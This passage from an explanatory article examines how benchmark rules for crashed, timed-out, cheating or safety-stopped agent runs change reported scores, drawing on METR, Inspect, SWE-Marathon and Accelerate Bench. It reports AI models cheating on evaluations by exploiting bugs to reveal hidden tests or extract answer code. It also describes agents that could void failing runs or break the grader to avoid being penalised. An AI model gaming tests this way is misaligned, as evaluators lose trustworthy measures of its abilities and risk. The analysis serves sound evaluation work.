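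A lower void rate in the second copy could mean that the agent had been voiding failing runs and now does so less, or that it learned to use less memory. The two explanations predict different patterns. With a baseline of 0.5, the earlier detection formula implies that penalizing half the voids removes the gain from voiding runs with a 25% to 50% chance of success, but not runs with a chance below 25%. An agent that had been voiding runs should therefore stop mainly in the 25% to 50% range, while one that learned to use less memory should crash less often whatever the run's chance of success.

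The test penalizes some runs for faults the agent didn't cause. If machines spoil 2% of runs, the second copy gets a false failure in 1% of runs. The comparison missing from Pu and colleagues' paper is the same experiment, but with all spoiled runs penalized instead of half, which would double the number of false failures.

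## What each rule does to a reported score

The rule for spoiled runs affects a finished model's test score, even though it no longer affects what the model learns. The effect can be large even if the model has never learned to void a run. People use these scores to choose between models and to judge how dangerous a model might be.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It runs a model on software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

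GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. On one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

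METR disqualified these runs, though they had not crashed, because their ordinary scores would not have measured the ability it was testing. It then had to decide how to count them, as a tester does after a crash.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
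| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

At forty hours a week, these horizons range from a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks. The upper end of the interval for discarding is more than five years.

That interval is so wide because discarding left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Short tasks that a model nearly always solves provide little information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Without results from longer tasks, a tester has to extend a curve from the short ones, and small differences in those results greatly change the estimate. Suppose a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks, and the tester has no results for tasks longer than four hours. If the model passes 75% of the four-hour tasks, a standard curve (logistic, with task length on a logarithmic scale) crosses 50% at 16 hours. If it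 passes 85%, the curve crosses at more than 700 hours.

Discarding the runs where the model cheated would measure its honest ability only if it had cheated on a random selection of tasks. A model has more to gain by cheating on tasks it can't otherwise solve, so the 71-hour figure is probably too high for honest work. The 11.3-hour figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. That figure also depends on how often the model cheats, which METR believes can vary with the prompt and the wording of the task. Rewording the instructions could therefore change the time horizon without changing the model's ability.

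METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. Closing the loopholes, rerunning the affected tasks, and counting every new run however it ended would give a more direct estimate.

### Averages over finished runs

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients leave a trial. Suppose 100 patients take a new drug and 100 take a placebo. The drug has unpleasant side effects, so 30 patients stop taking it, and 50 of the other 70 recover. In the placebo group, 10 patients stop and 55 of the other 90 recover.

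| Group | Recoveries among patients who finished | Recoveries among everyone enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 50 of 70 (71%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Placebo | 55 of 90 (61%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

The drug looks better than the placebo among patients who finished, and worse among everyone enrolled. Researchers therefore commonly use intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every patient in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they finished. The figures for everyone enrolled assume that no patient who stopped treatment recovered. Careful researchers follow up those patients and use their real results, much as a trainer using the estimate rule finishes an interrupted run.

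Now suppose a tester plans 100 runs of an agent and gets 60 passes, 30 failures and 10 voids, again counting voids whoever caused them. Discarding the voids gives a score of 60/90, or 66.7%. Scoring them as failures gives 60/100, or 60%. The score the agent would have had without any faults must lie within these bounds:

passes / planned runs ≤ score ≤ (passes + voids) / planned runs

Here the bounds are 60% and 70%. The 10-point gap between them is the share of runs that ended in a void. Coverage, the share of planned runs that received a score, is therefore 90%.

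As with reruns, discarding distorts the score when the chance of a void depends on how the run would have ended. If the agent would have failed all 10 voided runs, its true score is 60%, and discarding them overstates it by 6.7 points. An agent that voids its failing runs would produce this pattern, but so could machine faults, which also spoil hard tasks more often. Discarding can also understate the score. If the only good solution to some tasks needs so much memory that it crashes the sandbox, the voids are mostly lost successes and the true score is closer to 70%.

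A larger test doesn't solve this. With 90 scored runs, the standard error of the 66.7% figure is about 5 points. With 9,000 scored runs and 1,000 voids, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, but the bounds are still 60% and 70%. A confidence interval that ignores the voids can therefore be very narrow and still miss the true score.

The choice of rule can also change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose a second model gets 63 passes, 35 failures and 2 voids.

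| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, failures, voids | 60, 30, 10 | 63, 35, 2 |
| Score if voids are discarded | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Score if voids are failures | 60% | 63% |
| Bounds | 60% to 70% | 63% to 65% |

Model A scores higher under the discard rule, and Model B scores higher under the failure rule. Since B's bounds lie inside A's, these counts can't show which model is better, even before allowing for chance.

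### How Inspect counts a broken run

In UK AISI's Inspect framework, a sample's scorer can return a verdict, raise an error, or record that it could not reach a verdict. By default, only verdicts enter the average, so the accuracy in the earlier four-sample example was 1/2, with one right answer out of two verdicts. If the error in that example had occurred while the agent was still working, the tester could have told Inspect to score the unfinished work. An incorrect verdict on that work would have lowered the accuracy to 1/3.

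UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes the settings that control this. Between them, they cover most of the choices a tester has.

| Setting | What happens to a sample with an error | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error (the default) | The whole test stops | None until the tester resumes |
| Tolerate a chosen number or share of errors | The sample gets no score | Discard |
| Retry samples with errors | A new attempt replaces the broken one | Discard, with a rerun |
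| Score samples with errors | The unfinished work gets a score | Failure, if unfinished work fails |

By default, Inspect stops the test when an error occurs, so the tester can't overlook the error. But testers usually resume by rerunning only the samples that didn't finish, so they may end up using the discard rule with a rerun without having chosen it. When an agent refuses a task, Inspect by default scores whatever the agent produced before refusing, so a hard task stays in the average even if the model declines it. If a tester turns on the option to treat refusals as errors and also tolerates errors, the model can keep a hard task out of its average by refusing it.

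UK AISI warns that retries can shift the results. If a bug in the agent causes errors only on certain kinds of input, the agent gets extra attempts at exactly those inputs, which can raise its chance of passing them. UK AISI advises testers to check afterwards that retried samples don't have significantly different results from the rest. Similar results don't fully rule out a shift. If the agent would have failed most of the broken samples without the error, a 50% success rate on the retries is an improvement, even if the other samples have the same rate. Inspect records the original errors, so a tester can also calculate the score with every first error counted as a failure.

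Inspect can overstate coverage when a tester runs each sample several times. The framework combines the attempts at a sample into one score before it counts how many samples it scored. If one of two attempts is correct and the other has no verdict, the usual averaging method gives the sample a score of 1.0, and Inspect counts it as scored. A test with 100 such samples would report 100% accuracy and no unscored samples, although half of the attempts had no verdict. Averaging can also erase the recorded reason for a missing verdict and the label that separates an empty answer from a wrong one. The results for individual attempts keep this information, so testers should calculate coverage from those.

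Inspect also records whether the agent or the grading model produced an unusable output, and counts only the agent's as a failure. But the grading model reads the agent's answer, so an agent could in principle write something that makes the grader's reply unreadable. Inspect would then attribute the fault to the grader and not count it as a failure, even though the agent caused it.

### What published benchmarks leave out

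Benchmarks differ in which endings they exclude, and some exclude runs only when analysing why agents fail. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repaired a set of command-line tasks and released it as Terminal-Bench 2.1. For its breakdown of failures, it kept only passes, finished wrong answers and timeouts, and filtered out about 27% of the original trials as infrastructure errors. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 projects that would take human experts 40 to 400 hours each. It excluded 220 of the 746 failed trials it examined from its analysis of causes.

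Other benchmarks apply their rules to the headline score. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 32 tasks in which agents try to make scientific programs run faster. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests how a main agent handles reports that arrive from its subagents while it is working. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has 146 problems in analysing biological data. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench, which tests whether agents gather the necessary evidence before taking actions such as issuing a refund.

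| Benchmark | What the testers exclude or rerun | What they count as it stands | Could an agent bring about an excluded ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (failure analysis) | About 27% of trials, for faults such as sandbox crashes and provider interruptions | Timeouts, graded on the work left behind | Yes, if it can crash its sandbox |
| SWE-Marathon (failure analysis) | 141 trials that broke before the agent acted and 79 with too little evidence to classify | Timeouts, early stops and cheating | Not the 141, but possibly some of the 79, by leaving an unclear record |
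| Accelerate Bench 1.1 | Infrastructure and model-API failures, replaced by new runs | Timeouts, running out of memory and safety stops | Only if its fault passes for an outside failure |
| Async-RBench | Infrastructure failures, rerun | Stopping before the key report arrives | Only if its fault passes for an outside failure |
| SpatialBench | No stated exclusions | All 119 runs that reached the 100-step limit | No, because there is no stated excluded ending |
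| SafeActBench | Infrastructure failures, of which there were none | Errors by the agent | Only if its fault passes for an outside failure |

The two failure analyses don't show that anyone removed the same runs from the headline scores. If a headline score did leave out 27% of planned runs, its bounds would be 27 points apart, more than the gap between many competing models.

Exclusions can also distort an account of why agents fail. In SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues classified 526 failures, of which 81 (15.4%) involved cheating. They left out 79 trials that had too little evidence. Adding these back would make the share 13.4% if none of them involved cheating and 26.4% if all of them did. The 141 trials that broke before the agent acted can stay out, since they contain no agent behaviour.

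SWE-Marathon also shows how discarding cheating runs would favour the models that cheat most. Across its 1,300 trials, 132 submissions contained a clear attempt to bypass the tests, and none of them earned a reward. GPT-5.5 made such submissions in 26.0% of its trials and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. If both had solved 20% of their trials, removing the cheating runs would raise GPT-5.5's score to 27% and leave Claude Opus 4.7's at about 20%.

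A similar change would have affected the ranking in SpatialBench. All 119 runs that reached the step limit belonged to Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, and all of them failed. Those two models averaged more than seven formatting errors per run, which used up many of their steps. Together they passed 208 of 876 runs, or 23.7%. If Workman and colleagues had treated the limit as an outside interruption and left out the runs that reached it, the models' combined score would have risen to 27.5%, about level with GPT-5.1's 27.4%.

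Scoring timeouts as failures makes the score depend on the time limit. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with the general-purpose Terminus-2 harness. The gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limits by up to 32 times, so it had mostly reflected a difference in speed. This rule is reasonable if speed is part of the task, but a reader who saw only the scores might think that one harness let the model solve problems the other didn't.

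Grading what a timed-out agent leaves behind avoids some false failures. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, 11.8% of graded timeouts pass. At that rate, if 20 of 100 runs timed out and the tester scored them all zero without checking, the reported score would be about 2.4 points too low.

Zeng and colleagues score a run as zero if the main agent stops before the key report reaches it, and they include that run in the average. This removes an easy way to escape a hard test, but they acknowledge that the score mixes early stopping with poor handling of the report. Their rule for reruns also missed some faults. People checked 405 randomly chosen runs and agreed with 96.6% of the automated scoring decisions. All the disagreements came from infrastructure failures that had produced wrong but ordinary-looking scores. Zeng and colleagues fixed the faults and reran the affected runs.

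### Safety stops in Accelerate Bench

Some spoiled runs aren't clearly the fault of the agent or the machine. In Accelerate Bench, the provider's safety system stopped three runs by Claude Opus 5.5 because it classified their content as related to cybersecurity or biology. Normally, the Claude Code harness would have passed the flagged request to an older Claude model and continued. But the researchers' own connection sent every request to the model under test, so the runs ended.

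The agent wrote the requests, the provider's software stopped them, and the testers' setup blocked the fallback. Liu and colleagues scored the three runs as zero but also published other results.

| Treatment of the three stopped runs | Claude Opus 5.5's score |
|---|---|
| Score as zero | 59.4% |
| Leave out the three tasks | 65.6% |
| Use Claude Sonnet 5.5's results on those tasks | 65.2% |

A task's score is the share of the original running time that the agent saves, so no real program can reach 100%. If Opus had scored 100% on all three tasks, its average would have been 68.8%, compared with 67.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which led the benchmark. To match Sonnet, Opus would have needed to average about 85% on the three tasks, with programs nearly seven times as fast as the originals. Sonnet averaged about 62% on the same tasks. The stopped runs therefore make a large difference to Opus's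 score but probably didn't keep it out of first place.

The most useful figure depends on the reader. A company using Opus through the same connection would have its work stopped too, so 59.4% is the better guide. A company with the fallback would expect a result closer to the one with substituted runs, though the fallback would be an older model than Sonnet 5.5. Someone studying how well the model optimizes programs would learn more from the 29 tasks it could finish, if they compared it with other models on the same 29.

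### What a report should disclose

Testers should choose the rule before they see any results. Otherwise they can pick whichever one favours their model, as in the comparison of Models A and B. The rule has to name the difficult cases, such as cheating, running out of memory, reaching a time limit and being stopped by a safety system. It should also specify what happens after a rerun. In Accelerate Bench 1.1, the testers decide in advance which new run replaces a spoiled one and use its result whatever it is.

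Coverage should appear next to each model's score. Lin and colleagues report it separately for SafeActBench, where it was 100% for all ten combinations of model and harness. With full coverage, the three rules give the same score. Du and colleagues found that exclusion rates can differ greatly even between harnesses running the same model, so a single coverage figure for the whole benchmark isn't enough.

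A report should also count unscored runs by cause. The earlier version of Accelerate Bench gives an unusually full account of these runs for eight agents that ran each task three times. The agents had 768 scored runs and 427 unscored ones.

| Reason a run went unscored | Runs |
|---|---|
| The model's API failed after every retry | 215 |
| The infrastructure cancelled the run | 108 |
| The run was valid, but three more recent ones existed | 65 |
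| The infrastructure caused an error during the run | 18 |
| A continuation replaced the run | 13 |
| The cause was unclear | 4 |
| The scoring software failed or gave no result | 4 |

This table shows that outside failures were common and that very few had an unclear cause. The counts combine all eight agents, so they don't show whether one agent had many more interruptions than the others. A separate table for each agent would show that.

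A report needs to state separately how many reruns there were and whether they gave the agent any advantage. In the earlier version of Accelerate Bench, some interrupted runs continued from where they had stopped, but with a fresh eight-hour limit. Liu and colleagues checked 91 of these continuations. In 10 of them, the original run and its continuation together took more than eight hours, so the interruption had given the agent extra time. The current version starts a new run instead of continuing the interrupted one.

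A report should give the score under at least two rules. The failure rule and the discard rule are the easiest to calculate, and a large gap between them is a sign that the spoiled runs matter. The true score could be higher than the discard score, because the voided runs might have passed more often than the rest. Readers can work out the bounds if they have the number of passes, voids and planned runs. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol are a good example. A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would not have known how much it depended on how METR treated cheating.

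Such details can settle a comparison that the scores alone can't. Suppose Models A and B had these voids:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 60 | 63 |
| Failures | 30 | 35 |
| Voids before the agent acted | 6 | 1 |
| Voids after the agent acted | 4 | 1 |

If a random outage voided some runs before the agent acted, the tester can leave those runs out without favouring either model. That leaves 94 runs for A, with bounds of 63.8% and 68.1%, and 99 runs for B, with bounds of 63.6% and 64.6%. Model A would have the higher score if at least one of its four remaining voided runs would have passed. The tester could find out by restoring those four runs to the point just before the fault and letting the agent finish them. With only about 100 runs per model, the difference could still easily be due to chance, but more runs would reduce that uncertainty.
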